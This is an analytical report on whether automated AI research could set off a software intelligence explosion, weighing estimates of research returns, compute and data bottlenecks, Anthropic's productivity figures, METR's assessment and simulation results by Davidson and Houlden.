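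Both growth rates are uncertain, and here they cover different years. The estimates of efficiency growth that Cunningham and colleagues list include 1.5-fold a year for pre-training (the phase in which a model learns from a huge body of text) at small scale, threefold for pre-training generally, and tenfold for all software improvements together. If research effort triples every year, as they assume, r is 0.4, 1 and 2.1 respectively.

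The estimate of r depends just as much on how research effort is measured. According to Tadepalli, research and engineering staff across the AI sector grow by only about 23 percent a year. Counting these staff instead of OpenAI's would raise r from 1.2 to almost 5, while including the computing power spent on experiments as part of research effort would lower it to about 0.9. A laboratory's own headcount is too narrow a measure because its progress also draws on outside ideas, but many people in the sector contribute little to frontier research.

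### Estimates from several fields

In 2025, Forethought gathered values of r from several fields. Most came from Epoch AI, which measured effort by the number of researchers in a field. For algorithms in general, Forethought itself roughly compared a median improvement of 28 percent a year with growth of about 7 percent a year in American programming jobs and computer science degrees.

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill later estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. Their central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses these estimates as its main evidence on diminishing returns. The table gives 90 percent ranges where available.

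| Field | Estimate of r | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.4 (0.8 to 2.4) | Epoch AI |
| Computer chess | 0.8 | Epoch AI |
| Reinforcement learning, use of data | 1.6 | Epoch AI |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | Epoch AI |
| Solvers for logical satisfiability problems | 3.5 | Epoch AI |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 | Forethought |
| Computer vision | 1.26 (0.73 to 2.09) | Ho and Whitfill |
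| Language models | 1.89 (1.07 to 3.21) | Ho and Whitfill |

Only the range for language models lies wholly above 1, and that result depends on how Ho and Whitfill counted researchers. They counted the different people who had published papers in a field. But fields borrow from one another. For example, the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, relies on a technique from computer vision. Chan and colleagues point out that leaving out such neighbouring fields distorts r unless those fields' workforces grow at the same rate as the counted field's.

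The values behind the ratio are also a reason for caution. Averaged over Ho and Whitfill's three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01. The standard model rules out a λ above 1, because doubling the number of researchers would then more than double the pace of progress. The data evidently can't separate λ from β, even if their ratio is about right. This matters because the speed of an explosion depends on λ as well as r. Chan and colleagues use these values to calculate that software progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation. With the same r but a λ of 0.6, their method gives about three years.

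Forethought raised its estimate of r by up to a factor of two to account for improvements that multiply the gains from better training, such as better ways of running a finished model, and by perhaps another factor of two for new abilities that efficiency data miss. This gave a best guess of 1 to 4, which Forethought then cut to between 0.5 and 2 because the number of chips would be fixed. These adjustments are judgments rather than measurements, and any one of them could move a typical estimate across the threshold.

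### What the extra chips contributed

The most important adjustment lowers the estimates to account for a fixed stock of chips. The numbers of researchers and chips grew together in the years the estimates cover, so some of the gains credited to researchers may also have needed the extra chips. Forethought notes that each new scale of computing also opened up easy ideas that nobody had been able to try. With a fixed stock of chips, that supply of ideas would end, and returns could diminish faster than in the past.

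In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the sources of an estimated 22,000-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. They took a small modern transformer, undid its improvements one at a time, and measured how much more computing power it needed to reach the same performance. Most of the improvements had saved less than half of the computing power, and all of them together gave less than a tenfold gain. Based on other published work, they estimated that improvements they hadn't tested would add less than another factor of ten. At small scale, this leaves most of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained.

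Much of the rest seems to come from changes that become more valuable as models grow. Gundlach and colleagues found that LSTMs, the networks that transformers replaced in language modelling, needed 7.9 times as much computing power as transformers to reach a modest standard and 29 times as much to reach a stricter one. Extrapolating to the larger models of 2017 gives a gap of about 77-fold. Measured in doublings, the switch to transformers and a better rule for balancing model size against training data together account for 88 percent of the gains the researchers could reconstruct.

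The apparent rate of progress then depends on the algorithm used as the baseline. If a laboratory invents nothing and only trains a larger transformer each year, its lead over an equally expensive LSTM keeps growing. Its algorithms therefore seem to improve every year when measured against the LSTM, though they show no improvement when measured against an earlier transformer.

If these results hold at the frontier, measured efficiency gains greatly overstate what researchers could achieve with a fixed supply of chips. But the largest transformer that Gundlach and colleagues trained had only 29 million parameters, so the 88 percent figure depends on extrapolating to much larger models.

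Cunningham and colleagues accept that algorithmic progress has favoured large scale, but suggest why this might change. Laboratories may have found algorithms that suit large training runs because they kept making their runs larger. AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips would have good reason to look for algorithms that make better use of small runs, as university groups already do to some extent. This search might succeed, but we can't estimate how well from past values of r, because the leading laboratories have never had to rely on it.

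### The 15 percent threshold

Instead of assuming full automation, Cunningham and colleagues ask how much each improvement in AI has to help research for progress to sustain its own acceleration. They measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Progress accelerates if the product of three numbers is greater than 1:

- The return to research, which they put at about 1 because efficiency and research effort have both been tripling each year.
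- The proportional increase in research effort from a model that scores one point higher, which nobody has measured well.
- The response of capability to efficiency, which is about 6.5. Whenever effective training compute grows by a factor of about 2.7 (the constant e), the index rises by about 6.5 points.

The second number therefore has to be greater than 1/(1 × 6.5), or about 0.15. If a model that scores one point higher makes research 15 percent more productive, then with a return of 1, efficiency also rises by about 15 percent, which adds roughly one more point (6.5 × 0.15). If the boost to research is smaller, each improvement leads to a smaller one. One point is roughly the gap between Claude Opus 4.7 and its successor, 4.8.

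Anthropic staff's own estimates imply that each point of capability has so far raised their productivity by about 9 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI sped up engineers at all. In a later survey, Anthropic staff estimated that AI had made them about four times as productive. Over 16 points, that is about 9 percent per point, whereas 15 percent per point would have made them more than nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high. Research also speeds up less than staff do, because staff are only one of its inputs.

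But 9 percent is an average over a period in which the boost was probably rising. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, each of those points would have brought a 19 percent gain, which is above the threshold. The threshold also depends on the return to research. Ho and Whitfill's value of 1.89 for language models would lower it to about 8 percent, so even the average would pass. A return of 0.5 would raise the threshold to 31 percent. The calibration is useful for identifying which quantities to measure, but we can't yet use it to determine whether AI research passes the threshold.

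### Can more researchers replace more experiments?

Suppose every new idea takes a day of thought and a day of testing on a laboratory's only computer cluster. Hiring a hundred more researchers doesn't increase the number of ideas tested, because the cluster is already busy. Thought and computing are then perfect *complements*. If extra thought lets the laboratory choose better tests or skip some, the two are partly *substitutes*.

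Economists measure this with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ. The following figures show how much research a laboratory gains when its labour increases a hundredfold and its computing stays fixed, in a standard formula that initially gives both inputs equal weight:

- σ = 0 (perfect complements): no gain
- σ = 0.5: almost 2 times as much, and never more than 2 however much labour it adds
- σ = 1: 10 times as much
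- σ = 2.58: about 35 times as much

If σ is below 1, the scarce input caps output, so a shortage of experiments would limit research progress however much AI labour grew.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimated σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. As computing became much cheaper relative to salaries, the laboratories used far more of it per employee, which suggests that computing and labor are good substitutes. The estimate of σ was 2.58. If that is right, a fixed amount of computing would not stop an explosion as long as r was above 1.

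The answer reversed when Whitfill and Wu changed one assumption. A finding from a small experiment may not hold for a much larger model, so research may need experiments close in size to the latest frontier training run. Those runs grew so quickly that the cost of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than salaries, even though each unit of computing became cheaper. Laboratories still spent a growing share of their money on computing, as one would expect if staff can't replace such experiments. The estimate of σ became −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. An explosion would then require ideas to become easier to find as AI improved, in which case a constant number of human researchers could set one off by themselves. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible.

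The two versions also differ on whether better algorithms allow more experiments. After a tenfold gain in efficiency, a laboratory can run ten times as many experiments of the old size, which is part of Forethought's case that computing won't be a bottleneck. But if the laboratory uses the gain to train a much more powerful model, and experiments have to grow with the model, it can run only as many as before.

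Forethought adds that researchers can learn about large models from small ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. In Whitfill and Wu's model, however, a fixed ability to extrapolate multiplies the number of useful experiments by the same amount at every stage, so it doesn't change whether progress accelerates. Extrapolation could change that only if AI researchers kept getting better at it as the frontier advanced.

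The data can't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, each covering one laboratory in one year, and no direct figures for research computing. They assumed that it was always a third of training computing, based on a report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of frontier-sized experiments, so the data can't show how laboratories behave when that number changes. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate for the same company and year, in which final training runs used only about a tenth of research and development computing. Experiments would then have used about nine times as much computing as training, rather than a third as much. It is plausible that experiments must grow with frontier models, but the estimate of −0.10 adds little evidence for this.

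Even in the middle case, where σ is exactly 1, the model predicts an explosion only if r times labour's share of research spending is greater than 1. Tadepalli reports one estimate that computing takes about two-thirds of that spending, which leaves about one-third for labour. Ho and Whitfill's r values of 1.26 for vision and 1.89 for language models would then give 0.42 and 0.63, both below 1.

### Tasks that AI cannot do

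Human work can be a bottleneck in the same way. If half of all research time goes to tasks that only people can do, and every project needs those tasks, doing everything else instantly would only double the speed of research. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

This bottleneck shrinks as AI learns to do more of the work. Tadepalli models how fast it has to shrink. In this model, capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work a given stock of chips does on those tasks. People and AI divide up the tasks, which are complements. A software intelligence explosion then requires two conditions:

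- Efficiency: each doubling of cumulative research effort more than doubles the amount of AI labour that the chips supply.
- Capability: each doubling of cumulative research effort more than doubles the ceiling that the remaining human tasks place on research.

If only efficiency improves quickly, the tasks that people still do limit the pace of research. If only capability improves quickly, the same amount of AI labour must be spread across more and more tasks.

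Each condition requires a ratio greater than 1. The efficiency ratio is the growth rate of efficiency divided by that of research effort. This is r again, except that Tadepalli prefers data on the cost of running AI to data on the cost of training it. The figure for efficiency growth is a weighted average of four estimates, which range from 0.09 to 1.17 a year (at a rate of 0.69, a quantity doubles every year). Half the weight is on the falling price of running openly available models at a fixed score on a science test. The lowest estimate is the part of the gains found by Gundlach and colleagues that doesn't depend on scale. The weighted average is 0.92 and research staff grow at a rate of 0.86, so the ratio is 1.07.

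Tadepalli measures capability by METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a 50 percent success rate. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46 percent of that growth to software rather than chips. Tadepalli then uses the share of hours that longer tasks make up in METR's test to estimate how much more research work AI can do as the horizon grows. By this measure, each doubling automates about 60 percent of the remaining human work. The resulting ratio is 3.45, far above the threshold.

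To allow for uncertainty, Tadepalli drew random values for all the inputs 200,000 times. Both conditions held in 49 percent of the draws, only the capability condition in 37 percent, only the efficiency condition in 7 percent, and neither in 7 percent. Tadepalli warns that 49 percent is not the probability of an explosion. The simulation is more useful for identifying the main source of uncertainty, which is the rate of efficiency progress. Knowing that rate exactly would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty, while knowing all the other inputs would remove only 24 percent.

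The capability ratio of 3.45 may not be robust. The 60 percent figure depends on just 15 tasks longer than four hours. Fitting the same curve to all tasks longer than one hour lowers the ratio to about 1.4. Assuming that research tasks are perfect complements lowers it by about the same amount, and both changes together lower it to 0.5. The method also assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none that are longer, so it would count a short task as automated even if the task needed unusual judgment.

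Tadepalli's model leaves out the computing power that experiments need, so it can't rule out the bottleneck that worried Whitfill and Wu. It also leaves out some ways research could speed up. In the model, some tasks always remain for humans, so research is never fully automated. An AI with better research judgment than any human is modeled only as a more efficient worker on tasks that call for judgment, although better choices of direction might speed up the whole project.

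### Data and training time

Training data are a third possible bottleneck, which estimates of r handle badly. If a laboratory buys better data that reduces the computing power its next model needs, the usual calculation includes an efficiency gain but no extra research effort. Cunningham and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's claim that most algorithmic progress is progress in data, and an opposing argument that most algorithmic progress lets models get more out of the data they have. They expect filtering internet text to give only a one-time boost, while companies can more easily increase the supply of data for later stages of training and automate its production.

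Chan and colleagues cite a projection that, after 2028, the supply of internet data will grow too slowly to sustain today's pace of progress. AI systems already get around this shortage in mathematics and coding by learning through trial and error. This method also suits AI research, because an AI agent can change some code, run it and see whether training got faster. In biology, the equivalent test may take months in a laboratory. A shortage of data is therefore more likely to limit what AI can do in other fields than to stop it improving its own algorithms.

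The last obstacle is training time. Frontier training runs can last three months or more, and no estimate of r shows whether much faster research would still have to wait for them. Forethought replies that companies choose the length of a run by weighing the benefits of finishing early against the cost of computing, and would choose shorter runs if models became outdated sooner. Companies can also improve a model after its main training. In particular domains, a single such improvement has often been worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute. Chan and colleagues mention similar workarounds but have no direct evidence on how much they can help.

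### Narrow or temporary acceleration

The analysis so far treats capability as one quantity, but the feedback loop needs only the abilities that improve algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues describe a *narrow* acceleration, in which AI gets better at optimising AI while its other abilities lag behind. For example, AI might keep finding ways to train models with less compute, and these might produce still better optimisers. If useful medical data were scarce, each doubling of efficiency could add less to AI's skill as a doctor than the last, so that this skill didn't accelerate along with efficiency.

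They think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one, and expect it mostly in work that a computer can check, such as software and mathematics. It could broaden later. For example, an AI optimising for test scores might discover an algorithm that learns from far fewer examples, which would help in fields where data are scarce.

Acceleration could also be brief. Suppose training consists of two processes, each using half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process 10 times more efficient cuts the total computing power needed by 45 percent, and making it 100 times more efficient cuts it by just under 50 percent. Overall efficiency can at most double until someone improves the other process. Some parts of training are also close to a natural limit. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, optimising it can at most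 double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect progress to come in such "growth spurts", so an r above 1 during a spurt would be poor evidence of what happens afterwards.

A July 2026 test by METR fits this picture. AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Human work cost about $2,500 for each 1 percent gain in speed, and the returns to spending on it fell much more slowly. The agents' results came from one run on one task, so they are weak evidence about AI research as a whole, and newer models may keep finding improvements for longer.

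### The case for experiments

More historical data of the same kind would not resolve most of these disputes, because researchers, chips, data and efficiency all increased together. Ho and Whitfill therefore argue for controlled experiments. In one such experiment, Gundlach and colleagues retrained old model designs at several sizes and found that efficiency gains depended on scale, which a single average growth rate would have hidden.

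A laboratory could test whether labour can replace computing by giving its teams randomly chosen amounts of each and comparing their progress. Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI agents instead of human staff to make this cheaper. An even cheaper option would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would expect with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both. Their answers would only be opinions, but managers make this trade-off every day.

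Experiments have limits too. A trial that doubles a team's labour may reveal little about the effect of a thousandfold increase, which is the case that matters for an intelligence explosion. Only a frontier training run can confirm whether an idea from small models works at the frontier, and very few companies can afford one.

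## How much is AI already speeding up AI research?

Anthropic has published more data than any other developer on how much AI is speeding up AI research. The increases it reports are smaller for measures closer to AI progress itself. Anthropic's engineers merge about eight times as much code as they did in 2024. In March 2026, its researchers estimated that AI made them about four times as productive. By late 2026, its models were improving roughly twice as fast as before.

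### Who does the work

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic approved and merged into its codebase, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. At the start of 2025, before the company launched its coding agent, the share was in the low single digits. The 80 percent is probably an underestimate, because Anthropic can't trace every line to its source and other programs generated some of the rest. But the share doesn't measure speed. It could reach 100 percent without making engineers any faster if they spent as long instructing and checking Claude as they used to spend typing.

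Code merged per engineer is more informative. It stayed flat from 2021 to 2024, then rose to eight times the 2024 level by the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic thinks this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. Some of the extra code also goes into work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one type of error a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this. But Anthropic would never have had an engineer spend four years on them, so it didn't gain four years of research.

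A newer measure covers whole pieces of work. Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. If that work used to take 26 percent of everyone's time and the rest still took as long as before, delegating it to AI would make the company about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). The real effect could be larger, since AI also helps with the other 74 percent, or smaller, if people mostly delegate the least important tasks.

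OpenAI reports a hundredfold rise in the share of its research computing that goes to internal coding agents. That share must have started at 1 percent or less, so the rise partly reflects how little OpenAI used such agents before. It also measures only computing use, and agents can use a lot of computing power without discovering anything.

### What staff report

In its March 2026 poll, Anthropic asked 130 people on its research teams how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview, a new model, compared with what they would have produced without AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower. Many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question, and METR has found that developers can overestimate how much AI speeds them up. In its review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) also criticised a staff survey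 for its sample size, coarse questions and framing.

Reported gains have climbed quickly. In late 2025, heavy users at Anthropic reported a median gain of 2 times, according to wunan, a poster on the forum LessWrong. Cotra (2026) notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a year later, staff were informally reporting about 12 times. These were different groups answering different questions, so the true rise may be less steep. METR's survey of self-reported gains produced much lower figures, of 1.4 to 2 times.

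### From faster coding to faster AI progress

Suppose a researcher spends half of each project coding, and AI makes the coding ten times faster. A ten-day project now takes 5.5 days, with five days of other work and half a day of coding, so the researcher is only about 1.8 times as fast. Computer scientists call this effect Amdahl's law. Anthropic has already experienced it, as Claude now produces so much code that human review has become a bottleneck.

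A large rise in code output is still evidence of faster research. In a METR note, Kwa (2026) assumed that each line of code was as good and as concise as before 2025. Under that assumption, standard economic models all implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled the productivity of Anthropic's researchers. For instance, if research depends equally on code and everything else, with an elasticity of substitution of 1, eight times as much code yields about 2.8 times as much research (the square root of 8). Others at METR disagreed with Kwa, and his assumption about code quality is questionable. Many Anthropic staff thought Claude's code was still worse than human code in late 2025, and about as good by mid-2026.

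Faster researchers don't speed up AI progress by the same factor either, because they still need chips to test their ideas. Progress also comes from training models with more computing power, not just from better algorithms. The table applies Cotra's reasoning to a simple case. It assumes that labour and experiments matter equally in finding better algorithms, that algorithms and larger training runs each contributed half of past progress, and that computing power keeps growing at the same rate.

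| Speed-up of researchers | Speed-up of algorithmic progress | Speed-up of AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times | 1.35 times | 1.17 times |
| 4 times | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| 9 times | 3 times | 2 times |
| 12 times | 3.5 times | 2.2 times |

In this model, making half of a researcher's work ten times faster speeds up AI progress by only 17 percent. To double the pace of AI progress, researchers have to become nine times as fast, and AI then has to keep making them faster to maintain that pace, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Allowing for this, Cotra estimates that a doubling by late 2026 would require a speed-up of perhaps ten times, close to what Anthropic's staff report. Cotra compares a tenfold speed-up to ten days passing for the researcher for every day in the outside world. Giving each researcher nine assistants would achieve much less, because they would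 duplicate effort.

Other estimates of the speed-up needed to double the pace of AI progress vary widely. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research guesses about 5 times and understands the AI Futures Project's model to imply about 8. Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace would take gains roughly ten times as large as those it had observed. If its staff really were four times as productive, the required speed-up would be about 40 times, which Redwood Research thinks would far more than double the pace. Because these estimates differ so much, we couldn't tell from even a perfectly accurate staff survey how much faster AI is improving.

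### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The alternative is to have someone, preferably not the developer, measure the models themselves. Scientific American quotes the computer scientist Mark Riedl accusing the big AI companies of joining a "hype train" about recursive self-improvement. Between August and October 2026, Anthropic gave METR access to internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing, and METR interviewed about 15 employees. METR received no payment except free use of Anthropic's models.

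METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9.

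Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current speed-up, but thinks other factors probably contributed in late 2025. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes a public statement that supports this caution, in which Anthropic, after interviewing the people involved, attributes the identifiable gains behind Mythos Preview to human research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos Preview and otherwise the same rate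 of progress as before. The acceleration looks sustained only when Anthropic's unreleased models are included.

AI progress has sped up before for other reasons. Epoch AI found that progress on its index sped up by 90 percent in April 2024, which it links to reasoning models (trained to work through a problem before answering) and a greater focus on reinforcement learning.

The evidence for the 80 percent figure is mostly secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, on the grounds that it could help other developers. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but outsiders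 can't check that either. Still, METR's team saw the evidence and was free to disagree with Anthropic, so its judgement is more credible than a company's account of itself.

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold that is met when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and automated research is a plausible cause. The company told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but not on the assessment, thinks it already has. In its separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

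### Where models still fall short

Models do best when someone else sets the goal and a program can score the result. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. These gains depend on how inefficient the starting code is, which may help explain why METR's agents levelled off on NanoGPT, where human competitors had already found many of the improvements.

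Agents have also completed a more open-ended project, on whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23 percent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and what the strong model could achieve when trained on correct answers. Claude agents closed 97 percent, using 800 cumulative hours and about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The agents' method also didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

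Research judgement is harder to test. Anthropic found 129 points in real research sessions where a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour, and had its models suggest a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how each session turned out, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 64 percent of the time, up from 51 percent for the best model five months earlier. In 127 cases where the researcher's next step had been a good one, it rated the models' suggestions better only about 20 percent of the time. Such a model could save a researcher a lot of time by catching many unhelpful detours, but it is not ready to lead a project, because it would replace most good decisions with worse ones.

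In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on its own everyday work, and none met the standard it expects of its employees on any task. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble identifying the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, so asking a model to review itself may not fix these faults. Two Claude models had the only partial success, matching a contractor at analysing a data centre.

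Epoch AI studies trends in AI and doesn't build frontier models, so its tasks are an imperfect guide to work inside a laboratory. But the scores raise a problem for METR's estimate. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent on the tasks, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two are roughly equal on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index evidently doesn't measure some abilities that matter in research, so models could improve twice as fast on it without improving twice as fast at research.

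Anthropic argues that models' weak judgement need not hold AI progress back much. Ideas as important as the transformer are years apart, and most progress between them comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Models are already good at much of that work. But GPT-6 still fails some research debugging tasks, and as experiments become easier to set up, choosing which ones to run with scarce computing power becomes a larger part of the job.

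### Naam's case against a strong feedback loop

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the technologist Ramez Naam (2026) accepts that AI is helping to improve AI, but estimates that this feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Naam argues that impressive benchmark gains bring sharply diminishing returns in real research, and that keeping up the pace of progress takes exponentially more resources. Better AI may therefore be necessary just to stop progress from slowing down, which would explain how AI could make researchers much faster without visibly accelerating progress. In September 2026, Naam saw no sign of such an acceleration.

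Naam uses the model of Cunningham and colleagues, whose own calibration was less pessimistic than Naam's. They put research gains at 9 percent per point of capability and the threshold at 15 percent, so their feedback loop would have to be only about 1.7 times stronger to reach the threshold.

METR's assessment, published six weeks after Naam's essay, is the best answer to it. Anthropic's pace of progress roughly doubled without faster growth in training compute. If better AI were only making up for problems getting harder, the pace would not have changed.

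If Naam is right that the loop would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, each gain in capability now leads to a further gain 0.1 to 0.2 times as large, which leads to a still smaller one, and so on. Together, these gains make long-run progress 1.11 to 1.25 times as fast as without the loop. METR's central figures imply that AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast, which would require each gain to lead to another about 0.4 times as large. That ratio is at least twice Naam's estimate, but still well short of the 1 needed for acceleration to sustain itself.

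The calculation assumes the faster pace will last. A one-off boost, such as the arrival of the first really useful coding agents, could raise the pace for a year even if the loop were as weak as Naam thinks. Using METR's lower estimate of 1.4, which includes other developers' models, would also lower the loop's calculated strength to about 0.24, only slightly above Naam's range.

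## How fast and how far could an intelligence explosion go?

Even if fully automated AI research would accelerate, the result could be anything from a brief spurt to a decade of progress in a few months. Its size depends mainly on three quantities:

- The *initial speed-up*, which is how much faster software improves as soon as AI takes over the research.
- The returns to research effort, r, which determine whether the pace then rises or falls.
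- The distance to the limits of software, meaning how much better algorithms and data could make AI on a fixed stock of chips.

### Davidson and Houlden's simulation

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, combines these quantities in a simulation. The simulation begins when a developer can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI researchers that think 30 times as fast. This multiplies research labour by 900, while the stock of chips stays fixed.

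Having 30 times as many AI researchers, each thinking 30 times as fast, would speed up software progress by much less than 900 times, because researchers duplicate each other's work and still need chips for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, the faster thinking speeds up progress about 5.5 times and the extra researchers 2.8 times, for a combined speed-up of about 15 times. Surveys of human AI researchers implied speed-ups of 10 to 28 times. Davidson and Houlden used a range of 2 to 32 times, with a median of 8, partly because weaker AI systems would already have found many of the easy improvements.

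The distance to the limits of software is the most speculative input. Davidson and Houlden assume that training the first AI able to take over research will need about 10^28 calculations. A human brain performs perhaps 10^24 during a lifetime of learning, which suggests that AI training could become about 10,000 times as efficient before it matched human learning. Human learning could itself be far from optimal. A brain has around 10^14 connections but takes in only about 10^9 data points in 30 years, if it takes in one per second, and most of those have nothing to do with AI research. From guesses like these, they estimate a further gain of between 10^4 and 10^10. Allowing for uncertainty about the first gap, they put the total gain between 10^6 and 10^16. Since the effective computing power behind AI has recently grown about tenfold a year, they treat this as 6 to 16 years of AI progress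 at the recent pace. They concede that gains this large would far exceed anything in the historical data.

They estimate r by adjusting Epoch AI's estimate for computer vision up and down, which gives a median of 1.2 and a range of 0.4 to 3.6.

In the simulation, software "doubles" when it improves by as much as doubling the number of AI researchers would. By this measure, Davidson and Houlden estimate that it has recently doubled every three months. They also assume that software accounts for half of all AI progress, so a year of AI progress is worth eight doublings. The simulation repeats three steps:

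1. Double the software and add the current doubling time to the clock.
2. Multiply the doubling time by 2^(p(1/r − 1)), which shortens it if r is above 1 and lengthens it if r is below 1.
3. Reduce r by a fixed amount, chosen so that r reaches zero at the limits of software.

Here p measures how much extra researchers working in parallel speed up progress. At its median of 0.3, doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 1.2 times as fast.

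With every input at its median, the first doubling takes 11 days and the next is about 3 percent shorter. After 15 doublings, the doubling time is down to about 9 days, r falls below 1, and progress starts to slow. The first year brings about 4.4 years' worth of AI progress. A constant eightfold speed-up in software would have brought 4 years' worth, so in this case the initial speed-up accounts for nearly all of the faster progress.

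Davidson and Houlden ran the simulation many times with randomly drawn inputs. At least three years of AI progress happened within one year in 57 percent of the runs, and at least ten years' worth in 18 percent. For the same progress within four months, the figures were 41 and 12 percent. For comparison, OpenAI took about three years to get from GPT-2 to the first ChatGPT. The simulated progress comes from software alone, so any new chips would add to it.

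Forethought varies the inputs one at a time but doesn't rank them. The table ranks them using the results of the three steps, with one input set to either end of its range and the others held at their medians.

| Input | Range | Years of AI progress in the fastest 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Returns to research effort, r | 0.4 to 3.6 | 1 to 11 |
| Initial speed-up | 2 to 32 times | 1.3 to 6.7 |
| Distance to the limits of software | 6 to 16 years | 3.4 to 5.2 |
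| Benefit of parallel researchers, p | 0.15 to 0.6 | 4.3 to 4.5 |

The value of r therefore matters most. When r is at the top of its range, software gets almost all the way to its limits within about three months, and only those limits stop the explosion. The distance to the limits has little effect at the median r, but it caps the largest explosions. In 40 percent of the runs, the limits are less than ten years of progress away, so no value of r could produce ten years of progress in one year.

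The steady decline in r is a guess. Returns might fall sharply long before software reaches its limits, for example if further gains require enormous experiments, or they might stay high until software has almost reached those limits. The simulation also leaves out new approaches to AI, and the possibility that the current approach stops working soon after AI takes over the research.

Davidson and Houlden tested two changes to the model. The first, allowing for ever-shorter training runs, hardly affected the results, partly because the estimates of the initial speed-up already include time for training. In the second, AI takes over research gradually during five years of growing computing power. This raised the chance of ten years of progress in one year to 32 percent, but this version also used higher values of r and more distant limits. The gradual version is closer to what has happened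 since, as AI was already speeding up progress at Anthropic by late 2026 without having taken over its research.

### How soon would the pace rise tenfold?

Chan and colleagues calculated that the pace of software progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation. This result depends on how quickly the doublings of software quality shorten. With the λ and β they took from Ho and Whitfill, each doubling takes about 76 percent as long as the one before, and the pace reaches ten times its starting value after about 8.5 doublings. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, about the recent rate, nine doublings take 17 months. Software would then improve as much in five weeks as it did in a year at the old pace.

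The nine doublings in these 17 months would have taken about 40 months, or 3.3 years, at the old rate. That is much less than ten times the usual progress, because the pace reaches ten times the old rate only at the end of the period. If software accounts for half of AI progress, as Forethought assumes, the 17 months contain only about 1.7 years of AI progress overall.

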